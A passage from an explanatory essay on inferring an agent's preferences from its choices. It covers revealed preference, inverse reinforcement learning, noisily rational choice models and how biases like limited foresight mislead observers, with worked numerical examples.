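# Inferring an agent's values from its behaviour when its capabilities are limited

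## What does it take to read preferences from choices?

Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program, and the observer usually wants to find a preference ranking, an ordering of outcomes from most to least wanted. Economists have inferred such rankings from shopping records since the 1930s. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem around 2000, largely because it is hard to write down what a machine should aim at and often easier to show it someone doing the job well. The approach now works at a large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

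An agent's behaviour depends on what it knows, which options it notices and how far ahead it can think, as well as on what it wants. A gap in any of the first three can make it miss something it would have valued. But part of the difficulty of inferring preferences remains even when the agent never makes a mistake, so it makes sense to start by asking how much an observer could learn from a flawless agent's choices.

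### Choosing from a menu

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on observed purchases, since nobody could measure satisfaction directly. If a shopper takes x when she could have had y, economists call x "revealed preferred" to y and treat her choice as evidence that she ranks x above y. A single purchase cannot contradict anything, so the idea becomes testable only when economists check whether many purchases are consistent with one another.

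Suppose Ann takes the apple from a bowl that holds an apple, a banana and a cherry. The next day the bowl holds only an apple and a banana, and she takes the banana. If her ranking is strict and did not change overnight, it cannot fit both choices, because the apple would have to rank both above and below the banana. She has violated the weak axiom of revealed preference, which rules out choices that reveal each of two options to be better than the other. Lecture slides from Columbia University include a version for menus, under which an option that an agent picks from a large menu should also be the agent's pick from any smaller menu that contains it.

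Ann can also be inconsistent without reversing herself. Suppose she takes the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherry, and the cherry over the apple. Each pair came up only once, so she has not broken the weak axiom, yet no ranking fits her choices because they form a loop. If she had also faced all three fruits at once, any pick would have reversed one of her earlier ones, but observers rarely see every menu. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Supplement to Preferences*, therefore hold that social scientists who want a transitive ranking need the strong axiom, which also rules out loops.

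Prices make the test sharper. If Ann buys x when y was strictly cheaper, she could have bought y and had money left to spend. If more is always better for her, she must rank x strictly above y, so she can't be indifferent between them. The usual condition for shopping data, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, forbids any loop with at least one strict step of this kind. A shopper will pass if she maximises a utility function (a rule that gives each bundle of goods a number, higher for better) that rises with every good. Sydney Afriat proved the more surprising converse in 1967. Any finite record of purchases without such a loop fits some utility function that is continuous, rises with every good and has no increasing returns. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives a short proof.

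The proof is constructive. For each purchase t, with prices pₜ and bundle xₜ, one looks for a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, roughly the worth of an extra unit of money at that moment, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

The product pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle xₛ would have cost than xₜ when Ann bought xₜ. A computer can check whether such numbers exist by linear programming. If they do, the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ) across all the purchases serves as the utility of any bundle x, including bundles Ann has never bought.

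All this depends on assumptions that can't be inferred from the purchases. Unless the observer assumes that more is better, a constant utility function fits every possible record, because a shopper who is indifferent between all options might buy anything. The observer also has to know what the options were. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example in which a consumer buys one unit of good 1 when the two goods cost 3 and 2, and later one unit of good 2 when they cost 2 and 3. She buys the more expensive good both times, which is a plain violation if she could have bought the cheaper one and spent the change on something she wanted. But if the goods come only in whole units and she has nothing else to spend money on, she could afford exactly one unit of either, and someone indifferent between the two might choose the same way.

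The utility values from Afriat's construction also only rank the options. Any increasing transformation of the utility function fits the choices equally well, so Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, regards a single best estimate as useless and recovers a set of utility functions instead.

### Choosing over time

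Most behaviour is a series of connected choices. A mouse in a maze may turn left only because of what lies at the end of the corridor. Researchers model such behaviour as a Markov decision process. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the square the mouse is on. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as stepping north or staying put. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next, and its probability depends on the current state and the action. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number, and in the model the agent tries to accumulate as much reward as it can. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.8, a reward of 10 that is seven steps away counts for 10 × 0.8⁷, or about 2.1. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

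The value of a state under a policy is the expected total discounted reward when the agent starts there and follows the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives any state a higher value.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes the other way. In the basic version that Ng and Russell (2000) posed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer knows the environment, sees an optimal policy and asks which reward functions would make it optimal. Their answer, in the form in which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, is that the policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

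(M − Mₐ)(I − γM)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. M is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows the observed policy, Mₐ is the same table for an agent that takes action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The inequality must hold in every state.

The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so V = R + γMV, which gives V = (I − γM)⁻¹R. Then MV is the expected value of the next state under the observed policy, and MₐV is the expected value after action a. The condition therefore means that the agent could not, in any state, raise the expected value of its next state by switching to a once and then carrying on as before. The reward of the current state drops out because the agent collects it either way.

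For example, an agent on one of two squares, left and right, can either stay or switch. It moves from left to right and then stays there. The inequality implies only that the reward on the right is at least as large as the reward on the left. Rewards of 0 on the left and 1 on the right fit, but so do 0 and 100, −3 and −2, and 5 and 5.

Because the condition is linear in R, the reward functions that fit form a flat-sided region, much like the solutions of Afriat's inequalities. Krishnamurthy notes that revealed preference first tests whether the agent maximises anything at all, whereas classical IRL assumes the observed policy is optimal. To choose one reward function from this region, Ng and Russell suggest the one that separates the observed policy most widely from other policies. They call this a heuristic, which seems right, because the behaviour gives no reason to prefer that reward function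 to the others in the region.

### Adding probabilities

Bayesian IRL keeps the whole region and spreads probability over it. The observer starts with a prior, P(R), for how plausible each reward function is before any observation, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(actions | R)

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Koltun and Popović use the logarithm of an objective of this form, with one term for how well the reward explains the demonstrations and another for the reward's prior probability.

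The main difficulty lies in the last factor of the formula, because a reward function alone does not make any action likely or unlikely. Knowing that the mouse wants cheese gives no probability for a left turn without an account of how the mouse gets from wanting cheese to turning. That account is a planner, the process, good or bad, that turns a reward function into a policy. Once the observer has assumed a planner, the probability of the observed actions is the product of the probabilities that the resulting policy gives to each action in the state where it was taken. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes an IRL algorithm as one that inverts a model of the expert's planning.

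For a flawless agent the natural planner always takes a best action. In practice it is brittle. If the agent slips once, the true reward function gets a probability of zero, and no later evidence can bring it back. A common replacement is the noisily rational planner, also called Boltzmann-rational, which Skalse and colleagues credit to Ramachandran and Amir (2007). It takes action a in state s with probability

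P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes a now and acts optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. With two actions whose values differ by 1, the agent takes the better one half the time at β = 0, about 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and about 95 per cent of the time at β = 3. (Whether real mistakes look like this is a separate matter.)

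The same choices can support different conclusions about preferences, depending on the planner the observer assumes. Suppose Ann chooses between an apple and a banana on four days and takes the apple on three of them. The observer starts with two equally plausible hypotheses, that the apple is worth 1 more to her than the banana and that it is worth 1 less. After seeing her choices, the observer calculates the probability that she prefers apples as 50 per cent with β = 0, 88 per cent with β = 1 and 99.8 per cent with β = 3. With a planner that never errs, her choices have probability zero under both hypotheses, so the observer can't calculate which is more likely.

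### What even a perfect agent leaves open

Even if the observer has unlimited data and the agent always acts optimally, many reward functions will still fit the agent's behaviour, and relying on some of them would do much more damage than relying on others.

The worst case is a constant reward function, which fits any behaviour because every policy is optimal when every state has the same reward. It also replaces the preference ranking with universal indifference. Amin and Singh point out that more experiments do not help, because an agent that cares about nothing might have behaved the same way in each one. The observer can only assume that the agent cares about something, just as economists assume that more is better.

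Changes of scale are harmless by comparison. Adding the same number to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh compare the multiplication to counting in cents instead of dollars, and they treat rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as two ways of writing down the same incentives. Adding a constant preserves the preference ranking because, in a process that never ends, every possible history gains the same amount from it. (If the agent could end the process early, the constant would matter, because longer histories would collect more of it.) No environment would let an observer distinguish such reward functions, and it is hard to see why anyone would need to.

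A noisy agent's choices reveal slightly more about its rewards. In the formula above, doubling every reward makes the agent more reliable, so an observer who knows β can infer the scale of the rewards from how often the agent makes mistakes. But doubling the rewards and halving β leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, which is one example of the ambiguity that arises when the agent's rationality is unknown.

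Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel in pairs along a history, because the reward the agent gains on entering a state equals, after discounting, the reward it loses on leaving. Over an endless history, only −Φ of the starting state remains. The agent can't change its starting state, so the optimal policies stay the same. Skalse and colleagues credit this result to Ng and colleagues (1999). Suppose the mouse's true reward comes only from cheese, and let Φ be higher for squares nearer the cheese. Ignoring discounting, the new reward function adds reward for each move towards the cheese and subtracts it for each move away. Someone who read that function literally might conclude that the mouse enjoys approaching things,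 and no amount of its optimal behaviour would prove them wrong.

Shaping preserves the preference ranking of complete histories that begin in the same state. It can change the ranking of single steps or short stretches of behaviour, and also of histories that begin in different states, unless Φ is the same at all of those states. So the observer may know how the agent ranks whole courses of events without knowing which moments in them it values.

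If the reward may depend on the whole transition and γ stays the same, rebuilding the maze does not remove this ambiguity, because the shaping terms cancel wherever the walls are. Changing the discount factor can help, since the terms cancel only for the γ used to construct them. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents whose objective includes an entropy term (a bonus for keeping their actions varied). They resolve the ambiguity for these agents by observing the same reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Amin and Singh avoid shaping by attaching rewards to states alone, which rules out any term that depends on where the agent goes next.

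Chance also makes preferences harder to read from choices. Suppose a lever opens a left door half the time and a right door half the time. The lever is worth 1 on average if there is a reward of 1 behind each door, or if there is a reward of 2 behind the left door and nothing behind the right. Someone who only watches the mouse press the lever cannot tell these reward functions apart. But if the lever is rebuilt so that it always opens the left door, it is worth 1 under the first and 2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the transition probabilities change, a reward function that fitted perfectly in the old environment can be wrong by any amount for the affected actions in the new one. This seems to me the more serious kind of ambiguity for anyone who wants to know an agent's values and not just predict its next move in a familiar place.

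An observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching the same agent in several environments. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a walled grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, which lies on some of those paths. An observer who sees only that maze can't tell which. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new routes show that y does attract it. In a further maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y. At a discount factor of 0.8, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 means that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of what x is worth. The difference in delay therefore lets the observer roughly measure the value of y relative to x, as well as rank the two.

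An experimenter with complete control over the transitions can recover the reward function up to shift and scale, provided it is not constant. Amin and Singh's procedure starts with a knockout tournament in which the agent chooses between pairs of states until one best state is left. A second tournament finds the worst state. Then, for every other state, the agent chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which shows where that state lies between the two extremes. The searches run in parallel, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For 100 states and a precision of one hundredth, about twenty experiments are enough.

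Nobody has that much control over a real agent, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only place walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried 100 single mazes with a range of settings for the standard heuristic, and even the best combination misjudged some square by more than 5. A series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, was effective at identifying the rewards. According to the follow-up paper *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most earlier work had instead relied mainly on data from one fixed environment and aimed to mimic the behaviour seen there.

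These results all require the agent to act optimally in every maze, including mazes it has never seen. A mouse that heads for y because it cannot think eleven steps ahead produces the same record as a mouse that weighed both squares and preferred y. Checking whether the inequalities have a solution would not necessarily reveal that the mouse planned badly, because a constant reward function satisfies them whatever the mouse does.

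## How can a good option come to look unwanted?

If a systematic bias keeps an agent from choosing an option it prefers, an observer might conclude that the agent doesn't want that option, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) warn in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. The mouse that cannot think eleven steps ahead is one example.

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) use "revealed preferences" for the tastes that would make sense of someone's choices and "normative preferences" for those that represent her actual interests. They see no reason to separate the two when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but they expect a gap when a decision is complicated, when people have had little practice at it, or when its effects arrive much later. To correct for an error, an observer also needs to know where in the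 decision it happens.

### Five ways to miss something you would like

An agent may stop searching before it finds the best option. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) found that a significant fraction of commuters on the London Underground were not taking their best route. A strike forced many of them to try other routes, and the change in their habits lasted. Someone watching these commuters make the same journey every morning before the strike might have concluded that they liked something about it, such as a better chance of a seat. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map is more distorted, so some commuters had probably misjudged the distances as well as failing to explore.

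People can also walk past a good option without noticing it. Hyman, Sarb and Wise-Swanson (2014), in *Failure to see money on a tree*, studied people on a path beneath a tree with money on it. Those who were talking or texting on their phones were less likely to show awareness of the money, but they still avoided walking into the tree. Suppose a woman steers around the tree without noticing the money. An observer could reasonably but wrongly conclude that she saw the money and didn't want it, because she did respond to something on the path.

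In other cases the agent sees the option but misjudges what it would bring. Some workers put all their retirement savings into their employer's shares, which looks like a taste for risk. But Beshears and colleagues cite a survey in which workers on average rated their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. A worker who believes this may be trying to be careful, so an observer could infer the opposite of her actual attitude to risk. Experience does not always correct the belief. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt and their employees lost retirement savings held in company shares, workers at other American firms did little to reduce their holdings of their own employers' shares.

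Temptation differs because the agent may know which option is better. Evans and colleagues describe Alice, who sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. An observer who records only where she ate will conclude that she prefers donuts. Her route suggests otherwise, since another branch of the same chain was closer to where she started.

A calculation from Beshears and colleagues shows how a good option can come to look unwanted. Suppose a task has an immediate value of −4 to an agent and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. The agent gives full weight to the present and half weight to everything after it. In advance, both amounts are halved, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and she plans to do it. When the time comes, only the benefit is halved, so the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and she doesn't do it. An observer who sees only the refusals and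 assumes she weighs all moments equally will put the benefit below 4.

Finally, the agent may settle on the better option but fail to act on it. At four companies where employees had to sign up for the retirement plan, between 25 and 43 per cent had joined six months after they started work, even though three of the companies offered large matching contributions. Where the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86 and 96 per cent. An observer who inferred preferences from enrolment alone would conclude that most employees did not want the plan in the first case and that nearly all of them did in the second. But a change in the paperwork is unlikely to have altered what people wanted for their old age. Some who stayed out probably meant to join and kept putting it off, although others may have taken the default as a recommendation, which is a misjudgement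 and not a failure to act.

Plans can also fail through slips. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes a model of an agent that occasionally performs an action it did not plan. The paper notes that even 18-month-old infants seem to allow for such slips when working out what someone is trying to do.

These errors correspond to different parts of one equation. For a perfect planner, the value of a state is

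V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For each action, the planner averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and then it takes the best action. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, create imperfect agents by changing one part of this rule at a time. If the agent applies the rule only h times, it sees only h steps ahead. If it uses the wrong transition probabilities P, it misjudges consequences, for example by overestimating its control over chance events. A different way of discounting produces temptation, and a noisy choice in place of the maximum produces slips. Their list doesn't include an agent that overlooks an option, but the change is easy to write: the maximum runs only over the actions that the agent notices.

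In each of these cases R stays as it was. The agent wants what it always wanted, and only its behaviour changes. (Chan and colleagues also create agents that distort R itself, for instance by weighing losses more heavily than gains. There it is much less obvious that the agent is making a mistake.)

### Two exits and three observers

An example adapted from *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) can be used to calculate how wrong an observer can be. An agent can leave a maze by a nearby blue exit or a distant orange one. Everyone knows that blue is worth 4 to the agent. Orange is worth 10 under hypothesis 1 and 2 under hypothesis 2. The two hypotheses are initially equally plausible, and walking carries no penalty. The agent takes the blue exit five times in a row.

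Bill, the first observer, assumes that the agent is perfectly rational. The agent would then always take orange under hypothesis 1, so the probability of a blue choice is 0 under hypothesis 1 and 1 under hypothesis 2. Bill rules out hypothesis 1 after the first choice, and the other four choices don't change his conclusion.

Carol, the second observer, assumes that the agent is noisily rational with β = 0.5. She calculates the probability of a blue choice under each hypothesis:

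- Hypothesis 1: exp(0.5 × 4) / [exp(0.5 × 4) + exp(0.5 × 10)] = 7.39 / (7.39 + 148.41) = 0.047
- Hypothesis 2: exp(0.5 × 4) / [exp(0.5 × 4) + exp(0.5 × 2)] = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.731

The second number is about 15.4 times the first, so after one choice her odds are about 15 to 1 for hypothesis 2. She models each choice as a separate draw, so each further blue choice multiplies the odds by 15.4. After five blue choices, the odds are 15.4⁵, or about 870,000 to 1.

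Dan, the third observer, thinks there is an even chance that the agent cannot see as far as the orange exit. If it can't, it always takes blue, whatever orange is worth. If it can, it behaves as Carol expects. For one blue choice, Dan therefore averages the two possibilities:

- Hypothesis 1: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.047 = 0.524
- Hypothesis 2: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.731 = 0.866

His odds for hypothesis 2 are 0.866 / 0.524, or about 1.65 to 1. It would be a mistake to raise this to the fifth power, which would give about 12 to 1. The agent doesn't become short-sighted afresh each morning. Either it could see orange on all five occasions or it could not on any of them, so Dan has to work out the probability of the whole run for each kind of agent before he averages:

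- Hypothesis 1: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.047⁵ = 0.500
- Hypothesis 2: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.731⁵ = ½ + ½ × 0.209 = 0.604

The odds are now 0.604 / 0.500, or about 1.21 to 1, so Dan still gives hypothesis 1 a 45 per cent chance.

Dan's opinion of the agent's eyesight has changed much more. A short-sighted agent takes blue five times with probability 1. For an agent that can see orange, the probability is 0.0000002 under hypothesis 1 and 0.209 under hypothesis 2, which averages to 0.104. Dan began with even odds, so he now gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.104), or about 91 per cent, that the agent is short-sighted.

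| Blue choices in a row | Carol's odds for hypothesis 2 | Dan's odds for hypothesis 2 | Dan's belief that the agent is short-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 to 1 | 1.65 to 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 238 to 1 | 1.53 to 1 | 79% |
| 5 | 870,000 to 1 | 1.21 to 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 760 billion to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 98% |

### Why repetition convinces Carol and not Dan

Carol becomes certain because her model can attribute consistent behaviour only to the value of the orange exit, the one unknown that stays the same from day to day. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who can walk to work by three routes and takes the same inferior one four days running. If the observer already knows what the walker wants, a noisily rational model still predicts the best route on day five, because it treats the four earlier choices as independent mistakes. Carol doesn't know what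 her agent wants, so her model treats each repeated choice as more evidence about the exit's value. But people also repeat themselves because of habits, fixed biases and limited computing power, as Laidlaw and Dragan point out, so five identical choices may all result from one limitation.

Dan's model can also attribute the repeated blue choices to short-sightedness, which predicts an unbroken run of them better than either hypothesis about orange does. Each further blue choice therefore makes it more likely that the agent never saw orange, in which case its choices carry no information about what orange is worth. The first blue choice gives Dan some evidence about the agent's values, because there is still a fair chance then that the agent was comparing the two exits. After that, the odds between the two hypotheses about orange move back towards even.

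The same effect occurs outside preference inference. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine a laboratory test that shows whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy and is wrong 30 per cent of the time. One pot in a hundred is contaminated, and a contaminated pot tests "British" 90 per cent of the time wherever it came from. With each consecutive "British" result, the probability that the pot is British rises until the fifth test. It then falls back towards 50 per cent, because such an unreliable test should have given an "Italian" result by now, and contamination becomes the better explanation.

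Dan's odds for hypothesis 2 would rise and fall in a similar way if he were less suspicious to begin with. Suppose he gives short-sightedness only a 1 per cent chance. His odds are then about 13 to 1 after one blue choice and 44 to 1 after two, much like Carol's at that stage. They fall to 22 to 1 by the fifth choice and about 5 to 1 by the tenth. Even a small initial doubt about the agent's abilities therefore stops a long run of identical choices from proving much about its values.

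With human agents, the doubt about how far ahead they plan should probably not be small. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard method, which assumes that people plan over the full horizon, with one that lets their foresight vary with the situation. In a street-crossing game, the standard method correctly predicted 55 per cent of people's actions, and the variable-foresight method predicted 65 per cent. This suggests that limited foresight is a realistic explanation for what people do, though better predictions do not prove that the inferred values are better.

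Dan's doubts depend on the assumption that a short-sighted agent never sees orange. Gunn and colleagues note that if a contaminated test still carries a little information, enough results will eventually settle the question. Suppose the short-sighted agent looks far enough to see orange on one day in ten, and on those days chooses as Carol expects. It then takes blue with probability 0.905 under hypothesis 1 and 0.973 under hypothesis 2. One blue choice barely favours hypothesis 2, but fifty in a row would give odds of about 38 to 1 for it. So repetition can help Dan if the agent sometimes sees far enough, though far more slowly than Carol thinks.

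### Moving the orange exit

Putting the orange exit next to the agent would be much quicker. Both kinds of agent can then see it, so Dan no longer has to know which kind he is watching. If the agent chooses with the same noise as before, it takes orange with probability 0.953 under hypothesis 1 and 0.269 under hypothesis 2. Each orange choice multiplies the odds for hypothesis 1 by about 3.5. Dan started this stage only slightly in favour of hypothesis 2, so three orange choices would bring him to about 37 to 1 for hypothesis 1, and three blue choices to about 4,400 to 1 for hypothesis 2.

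Carol would learn from the same choices, but she is so wrongly certain that she would need to see eleven orange choices in a row before she thought hypothesis 1 was more likely. She also couldn't explain why the agent had changed its behaviour, because her model doesn't include the distance to an exit.

But walking usually takes effort, so an agent that switches to orange when it is close may have seen it all along and decided that it was not worth the trip. A cleaner test keeps the route the same length and changes only how hard it is to find. In Jacob and colleagues' illustration, the best route to the orange star is equally long in two mazes, but the agent heads for orange when the route is easy to work out and for the blue star when it is not. Neither a dislike of walking nor a low opinion of orange can explain that difference.

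## How far does it help to treat mistakes as random noise?

Carol used the noisily rational model, the standard account of human error in preference inference, and it left her almost certain of something she had little evidence for. Researchers still have good reasons to use the model, since several quite different arguments lead to the same formula and it handles occasional slips well.

### Where the formula comes from

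In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. If Ann picks an apple twice as often as a banana, she should still do so when she can also pick a cherry. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and that the probability of her picking it is its share of the total weight. Writing the weight as exp(βQ) gives the noisily rational formula. But the axiom fails when options resemble each other. If the apple has weight 2 and the banana has weight 1, Ann takes the apple two thirds of the time. Under the axiom, adding a second, identical banana would reduce that to half, although she has no new reason to want a banana.

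Economists start from an agent who makes no mistakes. The value of each option to Ann is Q plus a random shock that she knows but the observer can't see, and she always takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), her choices follow the noisily rational formula, with β equal to one divided by the scale of the shocks. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive and explain that economists accept it because it saves a lot of computation.

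Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, make no assumption about shocks. Suppose an observer has recorded a driver's trips and describes each route τ by a list of features f(τ), such as its length and its number of hills. Let μ be the average of these features over the trips. Many probability distributions over routes would give that average. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the averages allow. So they maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = μ and Σ p(τ) = 1. With a multiplier θ for each feature and a multiplier λ for the total, the derivative with respect to each p(τ) must be zero:

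−log p(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + λ = 0

and therefore

p(τ) ∝ exp(θ · f(τ))

The multipliers θ act as reward weights, so a route's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. The observer finds these weights by comparing the predicted trips with the real ones. If the real trips contain more hills, she raises the weight on hills and tries again. Rawat and Rust report that the method correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes Pittsburgh taxi drivers took on trips held back for testing.

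The 2008 version makes biased predictions when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a mouse can press a lever that gives 2 or −2 with equal probability, or leave it alone and get 0. Both actions are worth 0 on average. But the 2008 version averages the exponentials of the rewards, which gives the lucky outcome too much influence. The lever gets a weight of ½e² + ½e⁻², or 3.76, against 1 for leaving it alone, so the mouse is predicted to press 79 per cent of the time. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues removed this bias by counting only the randomness in the agent's own actions, which they call causal entropy. Their version predicts that the mouse will press half the time.

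These derivations give the same choice probabilities but differ in what the noise represents. Suppose Ann takes the banana one day in four. In the economists' version, she wanted a banana on those days, and someone who always handed her an apple would sometimes be acting against her wishes. If the bananas were mistakes, she would be grateful for the apple. Rawat and Rust also cite work by Matějka and McKay (2015) in which the same formula describes a person for whom gathering information takes effort, and who stops before finding out everything. An observer can't tell which of these explanations is true from how often Ann takes the banana.

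### Cheap mistakes, costly mistakes and the scale of reward

If two options differ in value by Δ, a noisily rational agent picks the worse one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)). At β = 1, that probability is 27 per cent when Δ is 1, 4.7 per cent when Δ is 3, and 0.7 per cent when Δ is 5. Larger mistakes are also rarer in everyday life, where shoppers often come home with the wrong brand of rice but hardly ever with dog food instead. Because the model gives every mistake some probability, later correct choices can outweigh a slip as evidence of the agent's values.

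How often Ann errs therefore carries information about how much she cares. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log [P(a) / P(b)] = β [Q(a) − Q(b)]

If Ann takes the apple 88 per cent of the time, the left side is about 2. The apple could be worth 2 more than the banana with β = 1, 4 more with β = 0.5, or 0.5 more with β = 4. No amount of choice data can separate β from the scale of the rewards, because only their product enters the formula.

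This problem matters in practice when an observer compares people. Suppose Ben takes the apple 73 per cent of the time, which makes the left side about 1. He may care half as much as Ann about the difference, or he may care just as much and be half as reliable. An observer who sets β to 1 for both of them is assuming that Ben cares half as much.

The problem is milder when all the behaviour comes from one person. If Ann answers questions about routes and also drives them herself, the same reward function guides both, so an observer can estimate how much more reliable her answers are than her driving. Only the overall scale still has to be set by convention.

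### Choosing a value for β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that earlier researchers often left β out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or used one rule-of-thumb value for every kind of feedback. To test whether this matters, they simulated people on a ten-by-ten grid with tiles in four colours. A reward function gave each colour a number, and they scaled these numbers to a fixed overall size, which settles the scale problem by convention. The simulated people gave demonstrations by moving across the grid themselves, compared two paths, or signalled a robot to stop partway along its path.

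Ghosal and colleagues estimated β in a separate calibration stage, using five pieces of feedback for each of four reward functions that the observer already knew. The observer then inferred an unknown reward function from five more pieces. They scored the result by regret, the value lost by acting on the inferred reward function, on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means no better than acting at random. When the simulated people were very noisy, using the fitted β gave much lower regret than assuming β = 1, and about the same regret as using the true β.

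In the simulations, setting β too high increased regret more than setting it too low. If someone makes a mistake that loses 2 units of reward, an observer with β = 1 gives it a probability of 12 per cent under the true reward function. With β = 5 the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so the observer will prefer almost any reward function under which the choice was right. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that, if the person never errs, the true reward function is a best fit at any β, which would make a low β harmless. Their proof seems to skip a step, because a reward function that puts the chosen option further ahead would make the same choice even more probable than the true one does. In the simulations, a β that was too low hardly affected regret, but it left the inferred rewards further from the true ones. An observer who wants to know what someone values, and not only how to serve them,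 therefore has less reason to regard a low β as safe.

A further test used people whose errors were systematic. Some were short-sighted, and some attended mainly to the most intense moment of an experience. With both biases at once, average regret was 0.37 at β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for an observer who knew exactly how the biases worked. So a noise model can account for much systematic error once someone has measured how large the error is.

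Fitting β did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best β for an optimist varied from one reward function to another, so an observer who calibrated it on one learned little about the right value for the next. When agents were extremely optimistic or extremely short-sighted, every candidate reward function fitted their behaviour about equally well. Extreme short-sightedness is more worrying, because the observer couldn't recover the reward even though the noise model matched the behaviour closely.

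The right β also depends on how people express their preferences. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β and less informative at high β, even when β was the same for both. A demonstration can carry more information because the person picks from every possible path instead of two, but a very noisy person will often pick a path that reveals little. With comparisons, the observer can choose a pair of paths that separates the hypotheses.

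They checked this with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were hard to give because the marker moved six steps a second and kept sliding if the person did nothing. Fitting β separately for each kind of feedback improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most clearly when the program used the fitted values to choose which kind of feedback to ask for next (p = 0.0001). The sample was small, and the researchers told people which colours to value. People may be more or less careful with an assigned goal than with their own, in which case a β fitted during calibration would not apply to their own goals. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends the same framework to six kinds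 of feedback, including ratings and corrections.

### Mistakes that repeat

A fitted β still treats each mistake as an independent draw, which is how Carol reached odds of 870,000 to 1 from one repeated choice. Economists make a similar assumption when they draw new shocks each period. Rawat and Rust note that economists can let the shocks persist over time, but that this makes estimation burdensome.

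Laidlaw and Dragan change what the person draws at random. In their Boltzmann policy distribution, a person draws a whole policy and then keeps to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

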